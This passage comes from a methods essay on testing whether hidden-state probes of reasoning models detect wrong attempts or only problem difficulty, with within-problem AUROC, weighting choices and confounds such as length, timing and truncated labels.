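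Here subtraction and the incremental test give nearly the same result. By the identity above, the text features add only about 0.002 and 0.004 to the probe, so the probe already captures almost everything they predict. Researchers can't know this without fitting the combined classifier.

Unlike a question-only baseline, this one uses features of the attempt, so it tests whether hidden states predict success better than a rough description of the writing. If the probe had only matched this baseline, it might still have detected attempts going wrong, since backtracking and repeated checks can be signs of trouble. The probe's small advantage does not show that it detects mistakes, because hidden states may contain more information about the problem's difficulty than the eleven text features do. To test the difficulty explanation, the baseline would need to include features of the problem.

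### The same increase on different data

A fixed margin such as 0.05 is stricter on some datasets than on others. The hypothetical alarm added 0.05 when the problems were very easy or very hard. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.5, the baseline would score 0.50 and the same alarm would add 0.30, only because the baseline leaves more room for improvement.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes dividing the increase by the headroom, the distance between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that the baseline information allows, and the ceiling is the best score that all the available information allows. If an AUROC of 1 is possible in both of the alarm's cases, the alarm gains 54% of the headroom in the first and 60% in the second, which is a much fairer comparison than the raw increases of 0.05 and 0.30.

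Garg tested the idea on small transformers that learned to combine the results of simulated studies. When Garg moved the models to a different kind of data, the gain in *R*² (the share of variance that a probe explains) from adding hidden states to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the probe recovered the same share of it, 0.95, on both kinds of data. The gain shrank because the new data contained less to find, not because the hidden states had become less informative.

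In that experiment, Garg could check the estimated ceilings against exact values. Nobody knows the highest AUROC a predictor could reach from 48 tokens of real reasoning, and an estimate that is too low will make the probe's share look too high. For most correctness probes, the practical course is to report the raw increase alongside the baseline's AUROC and compare increases across datasets cautiously.

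### Faults in the comparison

Small technical choices can create or erase an increase of a few hundredths over the baseline, and readers can look for signs of several of these choices.

The first two rows of Kirin's results contain such a sign, because the score for both sources together equals the score for hidden states alone to three decimal places. Kirin's older method joined 24,576 hidden-state numbers to a handful of baseline features and compressed them all with principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. In an early dataset, the baseline features retained only 0.011% of the weight. The "combined" classifier therefore made almost no use of the baseline features, and the reported increase was in effect the hidden-state score minus the baseline score.

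This fault tends to understate what the hidden states add. If Kirin had used the old method for the third row, the increase would have been close to 0.002 instead of 0.053. The fault also makes the fall from 0.153 to 0.053 harder to interpret, because both the baseline and the method changed between those two rows.

The solution is to compress the hidden states and then add the uncompressed baseline features. Alternatively, researchers can reduce the hidden states to a single probe score and add that, as Subhnil and colleagues did. The second classifier should then train on scores from probes that were not trained on the same problems. Otherwise, overfitting will inflate the probe scores in its training data, and it will give them too much weight.

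Fold assignment can change whether the interval for a close result excludes zero. Kirin's fixed code left one detail unspecified, the order in which the software assigned problems with equal numbers of attempts to folds. Over 31 random orders, the estimated increase ranged only from 0.052 to 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in 16 orders and included it in 15.

Subhnil and colleagues found similar instability in a separate test of a classifier that distinguished problems the model could not solve from attempts that went wrong partway. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier's lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.036 to 0.056 across six repetitions with different folds, and reached the 0.05 margin in three. A result from one set of folds may not hold with others if its interval barely excludes zero or its lead barely exceeds a margin. Researchers can save the fold assignment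 before the analysis and report how the result varies across other assignments.

An unsuitable classifier can make the baseline look weak. When Subhnil and colleagues gave the eleven text features to a logistic regression, it reached only 0.755 and 0.738 on the two models. The probe would have beaten that baseline by 0.059 and 0.071, enough to pass the margin on both models, so changing only the baseline's classifier would have changed the verdict. Comparing a flexible probe with a linear baseline is a sign of this problem.

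Leakage between training and test data can distort a difference much more than it distorts a score. When Subhnil and colleagues split the 4-billion-parameter model's data by attempt instead of by problem, the probe's AUROC rose only from 0.814 to 0.817. But the difference between the probe's miss rates for two kinds of failure more than doubled, from 0.037 to 0.085. A nearly unchanged AUROC is therefore poor evidence that leakage hasn't distorted a comparison.

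### Regressing difficulty out

Some studies try to remove difficulty from the probe's score by residualisation. They fit a regression that predicts the score from difficulty, subtract the prediction, and compute the AUROC of the remainder. This can also remove information about the attempt. Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a score that detects mistakes will be related to difficulty even if it contains no direct information about difficulty.

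The alarm flags 74% of attempts at problems with a pass rate of 0.1 and 26% of attempts at problems with a pass rate of 0.9, because wrong attempts are more common at the hard ones. Regressing its scores on the pass rate subtracts these averages, which lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.67 even though the alarm never used difficulty. The within-problem AUROC is still 0.80, since the regression shifts all scores at a problem by the same amount. Adding the pass rate to the classifier, as the incremental test does, would have raised the AUROC to 0.95 and still shown the alarm's contribution.

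Subhnil and colleagues also report a residualised score, which removes the effects of five variables from the probe's output: rated difficulty, the dataset the problem came from, the length of the trace, the length of the answer, and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 on the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 on the larger one. This fall of about 0.09 doesn't isolate the contribution of difficulty, because trace length describes the attempt as well as the problem, and an unusually long trace may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The remaining AUROC of about 0.73 still partly reflects difficulty, because a general rating differs from the model's own pass rate and a linear regression removes only a linear relationship.

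Residualisation is more defensible when the unwanted effect is mechanical. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treat the hidden states over successive tokens as a path. They measure how direct the path is by dividing the distance between its two ends by its full length. Longer paths tend to be less direct whatever the model is doing, and harder problems lead to longer traces. In the raw data, harder problems therefore had less direct paths. The researchers then fitted

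$$\text{directness} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{trace length}) + \text{remainder}$$

and compared the remainder with difficulty. The relationship reversed in programming, mathematics and logic, so that harder problems now had more direct paths.

A correction that can change the sign of a result needs checking. Gjølbye and colleagues repeated their analysis with other formulas for the effect of length and compared traces of similar length directly. A probe study that residualises its scores should run both checks and report the uncorrected, corrected and incremental AUROCs.

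## Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem

Correcting for difficulty requires a measure of it, and whatever the measure misses can still raise a probe's score. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem avoids the need for a measure, because the difficulty is the same for both. However, the model has to attempt each problem many times, and only problems that it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others can be used.

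### From attempts to a within-problem AUROC

A study of this kind runs as follows:

1. Sample several attempts at each problem, with the same prompt and settings and with the randomness turned on.
2. Mark every attempt and keep the mixed problems, which have at least one right and one wrong attempt.
3. Train the probe on one group of problems and use it to score the attempts at the others.
4. For each held-out mixed problem, compute an AUROC from that problem's attempts alone.
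5. Average these AUROCs over the problems.

A score that depends only on the problem gets exactly 0.5 here, so a probe has to beat 0.5. The grouped split also keeps the scores comparable, because the same trained probe scores every attempt at a given problem.

The confidence interval should again come from resampling whole problems. A study with 22 mixed problems has a sample size of 22, even if the model made 256 attempts at each.

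### Three ways to average

Suppose problem *i* has *rᵢ* right attempts, *fᵢ* wrong ones and an AUROC of *Aᵢ*. The average is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i A_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the weight *wᵢ* can be 1, the number of failures *fᵢ*, or the number of pairs *rᵢfᵢ*. The choice can decide the result. Say a model fails 128 of 256 attempts at problem A, where the probe's AUROC is 0.5, and 5 of 256 attempts at problem B, where it is 0.9.

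| Weighting | Weight of A | Weight of B | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| By failures | 128 | 5 | 0.52 |
| By pairs | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | 251 × 5 = 1,255 | 0.53 |

Weighting problems equally measures how well the probe ranks attempts at a typical mixed problem, which suits a system that chooses among candidate answers. Weighting by failures gives the chance that a random failure scores below a right attempt at the same problem, which is closer to what a monitor needs. Weighting by pairs gives the within-problem part of the pooled AUROC.

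Equal weighting is also the most sensitive to noise. If the probe's scores were unrelated to the outcomes, the AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 at problem A and about 0.13 at problem B, which has five failures.

The other two weightings differ most on problems the model nearly always fails. Counting failures gives a problem with 223 failures in 256 attempts 1.7 times the weight of an evenly split problem, while counting pairs gives it less than half the weight.

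These differences appear in real data. For one model in Zhou and colleagues' study of token-level certainty, the within-problem AUROC was 0.568 with equal weighting and 0.498 with pair weighting. Certainty appears to carry a weak signal if only the first figure is reported, and no signal if only the second is. Reporting both, along with the AUROC for each problem, is safest.

### What the attempts cost and which problems remain

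The number of attempts determines which problems turn out to be mixed. If attempts at a problem are independent and its pass rate is *p*, then *k* attempts give a mixed result with probability

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

| Pass rate | 2 attempts | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 57% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 8% | 28% | 92% |

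A study with eight attempts per problem therefore keeps nearly all the problems that the model solves half the time but drops most of those the model rarely gets wrong. Its result applies to problems of medium difficulty, not to the easy ones where a monitor is most useful.

More attempts per problem let the comparison include more problems, but the computation required rises quickly. For *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, each of nine models made 30 attempts at each of about 17,000 questions, or roughly 500,000 attempts per model. For a 2-billion-parameter model, that took on the order of 100 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. Zhou and colleagues collected 512 attempts per question from five models, for a total of 660,480 attempts and about 6.6 billion tokens.

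Even with 512 attempts, only 865 of the 1,290 combinations of model and question in Zhou and colleagues' data included both right and wrong answers. The other third drop out of the within-problem comparison, so such data can't show whether a probe would detect errors there.

Researchers who can't generate this much text themselves can reuse published attempts, as Bulut did. The data must include wrong attempts, because a collection of only right answers has no pairs to compare.

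### Within-Question Discrimination

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* described this idea in February 2025, for confidence scores instead of probes. It defines Within-Question Discrimination (WQD) as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Except for ties, this is the same as within-problem AUROC weighted by the number of such pairs per problem. The published formula gives ties no credit, while AUROC gives them half a point, so anyone comparing the two should first check how the code handles ties.

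The measure grew out of a puzzle about voting. A confidence-weighted vote can need far fewer attempts than a plain majority vote. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with only one possible wrong answer, a plain vote needs 40 attempts to be right 90% of the time. If right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten attempts would be enough.

The researchers tried four ways of getting a confidence score from a model. They asked it for a yes-or-no judgement of its answer, asked it for a rating from 0 to 100, averaged the probabilities of the tokens it had written, and took the probability it assigned to "yes" in the yes-or-no judgement, a method called P(True).

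They then compared WQD with two standard measures. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the success rate, and the Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. Lower is better for both. The second column of the table shows the share of attempts that a ten-attempt weighted vote saved over an equally accurate plain vote.

| Confidence method | Attempts saved | WQD | Calibration error | Brier score |
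|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Average token probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |

Of the three measures, only WQD ranks the four methods in the same order as their savings. The best-calibrated method saved the least, which fits the argument that a score can be well calibrated across questions and still be useless for choosing among answers to one question.

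The evidence is weaker than the perfect match suggests. Four methods would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and the middle two saved almost the same amount. The comparison shows that WQD predicts voting gains better than calibration does, but it doesn't test WQD against pooled AUROC, the measure most probe studies use.

WQD was a poorer guide to savings across datasets. With P(True), it averaged about 64% on the MATH benchmark and 57% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, yet the weighted vote saved 34% of attempts on MATH and 47% on Big-Bench Hard. The relative gain in accuracy, however, was larger on MATH (2.0%) than on Big-Bench Hard (0.9%). How much a vote can gain depends on the quality of the scores, how often the right answer already wins, and how the wrong answers are spread.

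Zhou and colleagues give an extreme case in which four of five attempts produce the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth is right and scores 2. The scores rank the attempts perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. Voting accuracy therefore can't replace measuring the within-problem AUROC directly.

P(True) did better than chance for all nine models on all four datasets, with WQD from 53.5% to 81.4%. So models do produce some information about individual attempts, at least when asked to judge an answer they have finished. Some of this information is visible in the text. Two evaluators who didn't know the scores read 90 attempts and found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of those with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence.

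### Difficulty shows early, correctness late

Zhou and colleagues asked when the two kinds of information appear. Their certainty scores are a simpler signal than the one a hidden-state probe uses. They tested two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics from AIME and science questions from GPQA-diamond.

The four certainty metrics summarise the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The logit gap, one of the two best, is the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the twentieth. A large gap means one continuation is much more likely than the alternatives. An attempt's score is the average gap over its trace.

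For the logit gap over the whole trace, right attempts outscored wrong ones in 58.3% of same-problem pairs and 80.1% of different-problem pairs. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-problem figure, because 99% of all pairs came from different problems. For the larger Gemma model, the pooled AUROC was 0.763, but the AUROC for same-problem pairs was 0.498, which is about chance.

The researchers then scored only part of each trace. The table shows averages over five models and three datasets. The middle column gives the probability that, of two problems, the one with the higher pass rate also has the higher average certainty. In both columns, 0.5 is chance level.

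| Tokens scored | Ranking problems by pass rate | Ranking attempts at the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole trace | 0.740 | 0.615 |

The first 1,000 tokens rank problems nearly as well as the whole trace, but they predict which attempt at a problem will succeed no better than chance. Within-problem AUROCs were between 0.489 and 0.514 for every model. The last 1,000 tokens do better, but the gain varies by model. Qwen3-8B reached 0.683, while the larger Gemma model reached only 0.533.

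Leaving out the tokens of the final answer changed the late signal's AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.628, so the signal doesn't come just from those tokens. But the model has usually settled on its answer by that point, so the signal comes too late to stop a bad attempt early, though it can still be used in a vote among attempts.

The two columns are not fully comparable. The middle column compares averages over hundreds of attempts, which are much less noisy than single attempts, and it includes problems that the model always or never solves. When the researchers kept only the mixed problems, which the model solves on some attempts but not others, the whole-trace figure for ranking problems fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-problem AUROC was no longer clearly different from zero. Part of that lead therefore came from the very easy and very hard problems. This doesn't affect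 the contrast between early and late tokens in the right-hand column, because both figures come from the same mixed problems.

### A vote built on the two signals

Zhou and colleagues turned the result into the voting scheme mentioned earlier. For each problem, the system keeps sampling until 32 attempts have an average logit gap above a fixed threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has 256 attempts. It then ranks the attempts by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The lowest-ranked attempt gets one vote, the next gets two, and so on.

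| Method | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 256 attempts | 78.71% | 100% |
| Plain vote, 32 attempts | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early certainty sets the number of attempts, plain vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early certainty sets the number of attempts, late certainty weights the votes | 79.54% | 17.6% |
| 256 attempts, late certainty weights the votes | 79.71% | 100% |

A plain vote over 32 attempts (second row) saves even more and loses less than half a percentage point, because the last 224 attempts add little. Using early certainty to set the number of attempts generates about 40% more tokens than a fixed 32 attempts and adds 0.17 points. Weighting by late certainty adds another 1.10 points without generating more tokens.

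So the within-problem signal, though weak, accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Applying late weighting to a fixed 32 attempts would test whether the scheme needs the early signal. The gain also depends on the model. With 256 attempts, late weighting raised Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 62.11% to 64.38%, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 84.98% to 84.94%.

### Rebuilding an early probe

David's probe is a good test case because it seemed to detect a signal almost immediately. It takes the final-layer states from only the last four tokens before a chosen point, reduces them to at most 128 dimensions with principal component analysis, and applies logistic regression. Its AUROC after four tokens was 0.84, but this fell to 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones.

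David compared the probe with next-token entropy and trace length, which together reached at most 0.59. Like Kirin's comparison with token probabilities, this does not test the difficulty explanation. The labels may add to the confound, because David capped each attempt at 512 tokens and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that length. If the cap stopped many of them before they gave an answer, the "wrong" label often marked problems that needed longer solutions.

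With one attempt per problem, David's data can't settle the matter. Bulut therefore rebuilt the probe on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems, all by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The analysis went as follows:

1. Bulut chose 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts and kept all 256 attempts at each. From each of the other 106 problems, Bulut kept eight attempts. That makes 6,480 traces.
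2. To recover the hidden states, Bulut fed the stored text through a compressed copy of the same model, which stores its weights in 4 bits each.
3. Following David's recipe, Bulut trained a probe at each of ten points between token 4 and token 512, always testing on problems absent from training.
4. Bulut computed a pooled AUROC from eight attempts at each of the 128 problems, and a within-problem AUROC from the 5,632 attempts at the 22 chosen problems.

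| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem, by failures | Within-problem, by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.515 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.498 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.510 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.526 |
| 64 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.478 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.509 |
| 192 | 0.572 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.530 | 0.509 |
| 384 | 0.547 | 0.509 | 0.513 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.499 |

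At token 4, the pooled AUROC is almost the same as David's, but the within-problem AUROC is at chance. The 95% interval for the within-problem AUROC is 0.466 to 0.527 with failure weighting, which Bulut had chosen in advance, and 0.481 to 0.562 with pair weighting. The intervals also include 0.5 at every later point. On these data, a probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.849 could not distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

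The result at token 4 is less surprising given that a hidden state depends only on the text so far. Two attempts that begin with the same four tokens have identical states at that point, so the probe must give them the same score. It can separate right from wrong attempts there only if they tend to open with different words. The later rows are a fairer test because the attempts have had room to diverge.

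Those later rows also differ from the original result. David's AUROC stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, but the rebuilt probe's pooled AUROC had dropped to 0.586 by token 16. The sample contains the same attempts up to token 128, so the drop doesn't come from short traces leaving it. Bulut attributes the drop to leftover information about the prompt in the last few hidden states, which fades as the model writes.

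The number of problems may also matter. David trained on about 1,200 problems, while Bulut had 128, and 22 of those accounted for 94% of the failures. With so few hard problems, a probe could easily miss signs of difficulty that David's probe found. The reconstruction also differs in its model, random sampling and much higher token limit. It reproduces David's headline number at token 4 and gives a strong reason to doubt the usual interpretation of that number, but it doesn't explain the later part of David's curve.

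### Could pooled training miss a real signal?

A within-problem AUROC of 0.5 shows that this probe doesn't separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, but the hidden states may still contain information that would. When a probe trains on attempts at many problems together, differences between problems account for most of the variation in both the states and the labels, so logistic regression puts most of its weight on signs of difficulty. Compressing the states first with principal component analysis makes this worse, because it may discard a small difference between right and wrong attempts.

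Bulut ran two further checks after seeing the main results. The first removes the problem from the hidden states. For attempt *j* at problem *i*, with *k* attempts in all, the probe reads

$$\tilde h_{ij} = h_{ij} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k} h_{il}.$$

Subtracting a problem's average activation from the activation for each attempt removes everything that all attempts at the problem share, and it requires no labels. The probe then has to learn from differences between attempts, and it is still tested on new problems.

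This problem-centred probe was at chance at token 4, with an AUROC of 0.490. At token 32 it reached 0.556, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588, and afterwards it stayed between 0.521 and 0.536. Bulut also shuffled the labels within each problem 12 times at several of these points. The shuffled data gave averages from 0.47 to 0.54, so only the value at token 32 is clearly outside the range produced by chance. That value is also the highest of ten, so it is probably somewhat too high.

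So a weak signal probably does carry over to new problems, and the pooled probe missed most of it. A probe like this needs the average state over many attempts at the new problem, so it could help choose among candidates but couldn't be used to evaluate a single attempt.

The second check is to train a separate probe for each problem on some of its attempts and test it on the rest. These probes don't have to generalize to other problems. On average they did no better than the centred probe, but on three of the 22 problems the AUROC at token 4 was high.

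| Problem | Failures in 256 | Its own probe | Centred probe from other problems | Median length, wrong and right (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 2,364 and 15,321 |
| 22 | 49 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1,299 and 5,168 |
| 13 | 17 | 0.78 | 0.33 | similar |

On problems 20 and 22, the wrong attempts are far shorter than the right ones. The model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning, and its opening tokens indicated when it would. This signal is informative about the attempt and carries over between problems, but it reflects whether the model starts by reasoning or by answering more than whether the reasoning contains a mistake.

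Problem 13 has no such difference in length. Its own probe separates right attempts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78, but the centred probe tends to rank wrong attempts above right ones, so whatever distinguishes them is specific to that problem. The AUROC is also close to 0.76, the highest value that shuffled labels produced on any problem, so chance may account for some of the separation.

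The three problems together account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so their high AUROCs raise the failure-weighted average by only about 0.013. If all 22 problems counted equally, they would raise the average by about 0.047. These data show the same effect as the earlier example with problems A and B. A failure-weighted average near 0.5 is compatible with a strong signal on a few problems where failures are rare. Bulut found no signal on the problems that the model failed more than 200 times in 256.

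Each per-problem probe trains on at most 256 attempts, sometimes with fewer than 20 failures, and can easily miss a weak pattern. In practice, these probes therefore can't be an upper bound on what a linear probe could find, although Bulut describes them as one. At token 32 they averaged 0.519, less than the centred probe's 0.556.

### How far the negative result reaches

The hidden states in Bulut's analysis are approximations because they come from a 4-bit copy of the original model. The copy's most likely next token matched the stored text 90.6% of the time. Some mismatch is normal because the original model sampled its tokens partly at random, though the temperature, which controls how random the sampling was, is unknown. The compression may also have blurred small differences between attempts, which would weaken a faint within-problem signal more than a strong difficulty signal.

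These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and from the last few tokens of the first 512. Bulut makes no claim about larger models, other subjects or the points where a model states a provisional answer. In Zhou and colleagues' data, information about correctness appeared mostly near the end of the trace, well beyond the range Bulut tested. The intervals also bound only the average, and with pair weighting they still allow a true average as high as 0.56 at token 4.

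Other work suggests that there is some usable signal. Kirin's comparison of attempts at the same logic puzzle, described earlier, gave a result above chance. *Tracing the Traces* measures how far and in what way hidden states change over a trace, and uses these measures to choose among several sampled answers. This method relies on differences between attempts, but better selection would not show what the measures respond to.

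Testing only 22 problems may have hidden part of the signal. The 106 problems that Bulut left out of the within-problem test hold 6% of the failures but 16% of the same-problem pairs. A failure there has about three times as many right attempts to pair with as a failure at the 22 problems, so most of those failures must be at problems the model usually solves. The per-problem probes detected a signal where failures were rare, which is also where 256 attempts give the fewest examples of failure.

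## Ruling out what else differs between two attempts

Two attempts at the same problem share its difficulty, but they can differ in length, wording and how early they reach an answer. One may also state its answer before the point where the probe's input ends. A probe that uses any of these differences can score above 0.5 when comparing attempts at the same problem, without detecting mistakes in the reasoning.

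Kirin's logic puzzles are a good example because the study checks several of these explanations on the same attempts. On the second set of puzzles, the 48-token probe described earlier scored the right attempt higher in 74% of the 73 held-out pairs. Kirin then scored every attempt with a probe trained on other puzzles, which made all 237 pairs usable. The right attempt scored higher in 71% of them, with an interval from 65% to 77%.

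The baseline that used token probabilities and puzzle facts scored only 52% on the held-out pairs. Kirin planned the held-out comparison in advance but added the checks on timing and wording after seeing that comparison's result.

### How soon an attempt commits

An attempt commits when it first gives a final answer in a recognised format. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the right attempt committed later than the wrong one. The probe's success comes almost entirely from those pairs.

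| Pairs | Number | Right attempt scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempt commits first | 185 | 76% |
| All other pairs | 52 | 52% |
| Total | 237 | 71% |

Ranking the attempts by when they commit, latest first, gives an AUROC of 0.78, higher than the probe's. Nobody could use that ranking at token 48, since nearly all the attempts commit later. But an attempt that will rush to an answer may already look different at that point from one that will work through the proof, and the probe could be detecting this difference. Kirin considers the result consistent with the model hurrying towards a wrong answer.

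A signal of haste gives information about the attempt that difficulty can't explain, but detecting haste is not the same as detecting a faulty step. A monitor based on haste would tend to pass slow attempts that contain a mistake and flag quick ones that are correct.

The 52% figure doesn't rule out some other signal. Even if the 52 pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 38% to 66%, and it is wider than that because some pairs share a puzzle.

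Two further tests are unresolved. On GSM8K, the probe scored the correct attempt higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). Commit timing hardly separated those pairs either, with an AUROC of 0.53. We would expect this if the result on the logic puzzles came from timing, but the interval is too wide to confirm it.

On a second checkpoint, the sibling model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the figure was 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval from 46% to 67%. The probe read only the first 32 tokens here. Kirin read 20 of these openings and found that most were still adding invented options to the prompt's list of answers, so they contained little reasoning for the probe to assess.

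A study can control for timing by comparing only pairs in which both attempts commit at about the same point. If too few pairs remain, it should at least report the AUROC of commit timing next to the probe's.

### Length

Trace length can predict correctness well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929 for length alone, across eight models on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark. Those figures pool different problems, and harder problems tend to have longer traces, so part of the effect comes from difficulty.

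Attempts at the same problem can still differ in other ways, such as length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small reasoning models make ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both right and wrong attempts. Wrong attempts averaged 5,541 tokens longer than right attempts at the same problem for one model and 5,910 tokens longer for the other.

In Kirin's puzzles the wrong attempts usually reached an answer sooner, and on two of Bulut's problems they were far shorter. Whether wrong attempts are longer or shorter therefore depends on the model and the task. A useful check is to test one probe on two datasets, one where wrong attempts are longer and one where they are shorter. A probe that relies on length should rank attempts the wrong way round on one of them.

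The simplest control is to have the probe read an equal window of every attempt, such as the first 48 tokens, so that the amount of text it reads can't help it predict the outcome. This doesn't remove length completely, because the window can still contain signs of how long the attempt will be, as the timing result suggests.

Researchers can also match lengths, for example by comparing only attempts at the same problem whose total lengths differ by less than 10%. This discards many pairs. Like regressing length out of a probe's score, it may also remove part of the signal the probe should detect, because a mistake can lead the model to backtrack and write more.

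*U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty scores, notes that length-matched comparisons are still observational. It adds a controlled test that keeps the question and answer fixed and inserts a longer block of reasoning between them. The answer's correctness doesn't change, so any systematic change in the score must come from the inserted tokens. The same test would work for a correctness probe.

### Labels that depend on the token limit

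Long attempts can also be marked wrong because they run out of tokens. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tend to be longer even well below the token limit, so truncation isn't the only reason wrong responses are longer. Truncation can still be the main reason in a study with a tight limit.

Kirin's first GSM8K test allowed 224 new tokens per attempt. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, 60.6% of attempts counted as right. With 448 tokens, the figure was 94.2%, but it covers only attempts with an answer that the software could read, while the 60.6% covers all attempts.

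Kirin's appendix allows a fairer comparison. The original procedure marked 747 of the 2,400 attempts wrong when they were right, so roughly four in five of its "wrong" labels were false. If every attempt it marked right was right, the correction raises the share of right attempts from 60.6% to about 92%, which is still a very large change.

Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't protect against this error. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 200 tokens on one attempt and in 300 on another. With a limit of 224 tokens, the second attempt is cut off and labeled wrong, so the problem counts as mixed although the model made no mistake. A probe that predicts which attempt will be longer would then score well in the within-problem comparison. The 170 problems in Kirin's first GSM8K test had almost the same measured accuracy, 59.9%, so many of their labels probably have the same fault.

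The remedy is to raise the limit until nearly all attempts finish, report how many still reach it, and give unfinished attempts their own category. Kirin's later tests don't label attempts without a readable answer. In the second set of puzzles, 36.3% of attempts still reached the 448-token limit and only 70.4% received a label, so the 74% result covers only attempts that gave an answer in time. Fewer than half of the sibling model's attempts gave an answer in time.

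### Finding the failing step

Comparing steps within a single trace holds both the problem and the attempt fixed, but the steps still differ in position. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could find the step at which a wrong attempt became unrecoverable. To label that step, they restarted each trace from many points and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The failing step is the first one from which this success rate stays at or below 10% for the rest of the trace.

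These steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion one. The researchers therefore built a baseline that uses only length. For a trace with *L* steps, it predicts

$$t = \text{round}\big(f \cdot (L-1)\big),$$

where *f* is a single fraction fitted on other problems. With *f* at 0.75 and 21 steps, for example, it picks step 15. A prediction counts as a hit if it falls within two steps of the labelled one.

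No single probe tested located the failing step better than trace length alone. On 2,289 held-out traces from the smaller model, the trace-length rule scored 46.9%. A probe trained to predict the failing step averaged 46.3% over ten runs and never beat the rule. On the larger model, Subhnil and colleagues tested a different probe, trained on the success rates, which scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

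The hidden states may still contain something useful. In each run on the smaller model, the probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the traces, and each was right on about half of those. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0. A second set of five probes, trained with different weights, had a lead that could be zero.

Two faults in the data may have worsened the probes' performance. The software read many hidden states too early, so for about half the traces the "final step" state came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because they rest on only 4 to 16 restarts per point. The result is a good reason to test any claim about locating errors against a position baseline, but it is weak evidence that hidden states lack the information.

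### Answers already in the text

A probe that reads a trace after the answer appears may be checking that answer instead of predicting the outcome. Earlier versions of Kirin's paper cut each trace at the line where the model gives its final answer and described the test as strictly pre-answer. But models often state their conclusion in the reasoning before repeating it on the answer line, so a trace cut there can still contain the answer.

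Kirin later audited 1,557 readable answers to 510 puzzles. In 871 of the answers (56%), the text before the cut already contained the right conclusion. Some cuts came too early and removed the reasoning, because the model had written an empty answer template before it started to reason.

Another fault of the GSM8K cut was that it made the length of the text depend on the label. The cut fell at the answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so attempts that reached the correct number tended to be cut sooner than attempts that never did.

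Kirin replaced both cuts with a fixed number of tokens and a detector for stated answers. The rule for choosing the cut used no labels and took the longest window in which at least 75% of the training attempts stated no answer, which was 48 tokens for the puzzles. The test left out attempts that had already stated an answer by that point, so it doesn't cover the attempts that commit earliest.

Before looking at any labels, Kirin read 20 of the training openings and found no stated answer in them. But the detector had missed one format, a bold "Final Answer" heading followed by the option, which 15 of 1,339 attempts in the first set of puzzles used within the window. A sample of 20 will miss a fault that affects about 1% of attempts roughly four times in five, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require about 270 attempts. Removing the 15 attempts lowered the within-puzzle figure for that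 set only from 68% to 66%.

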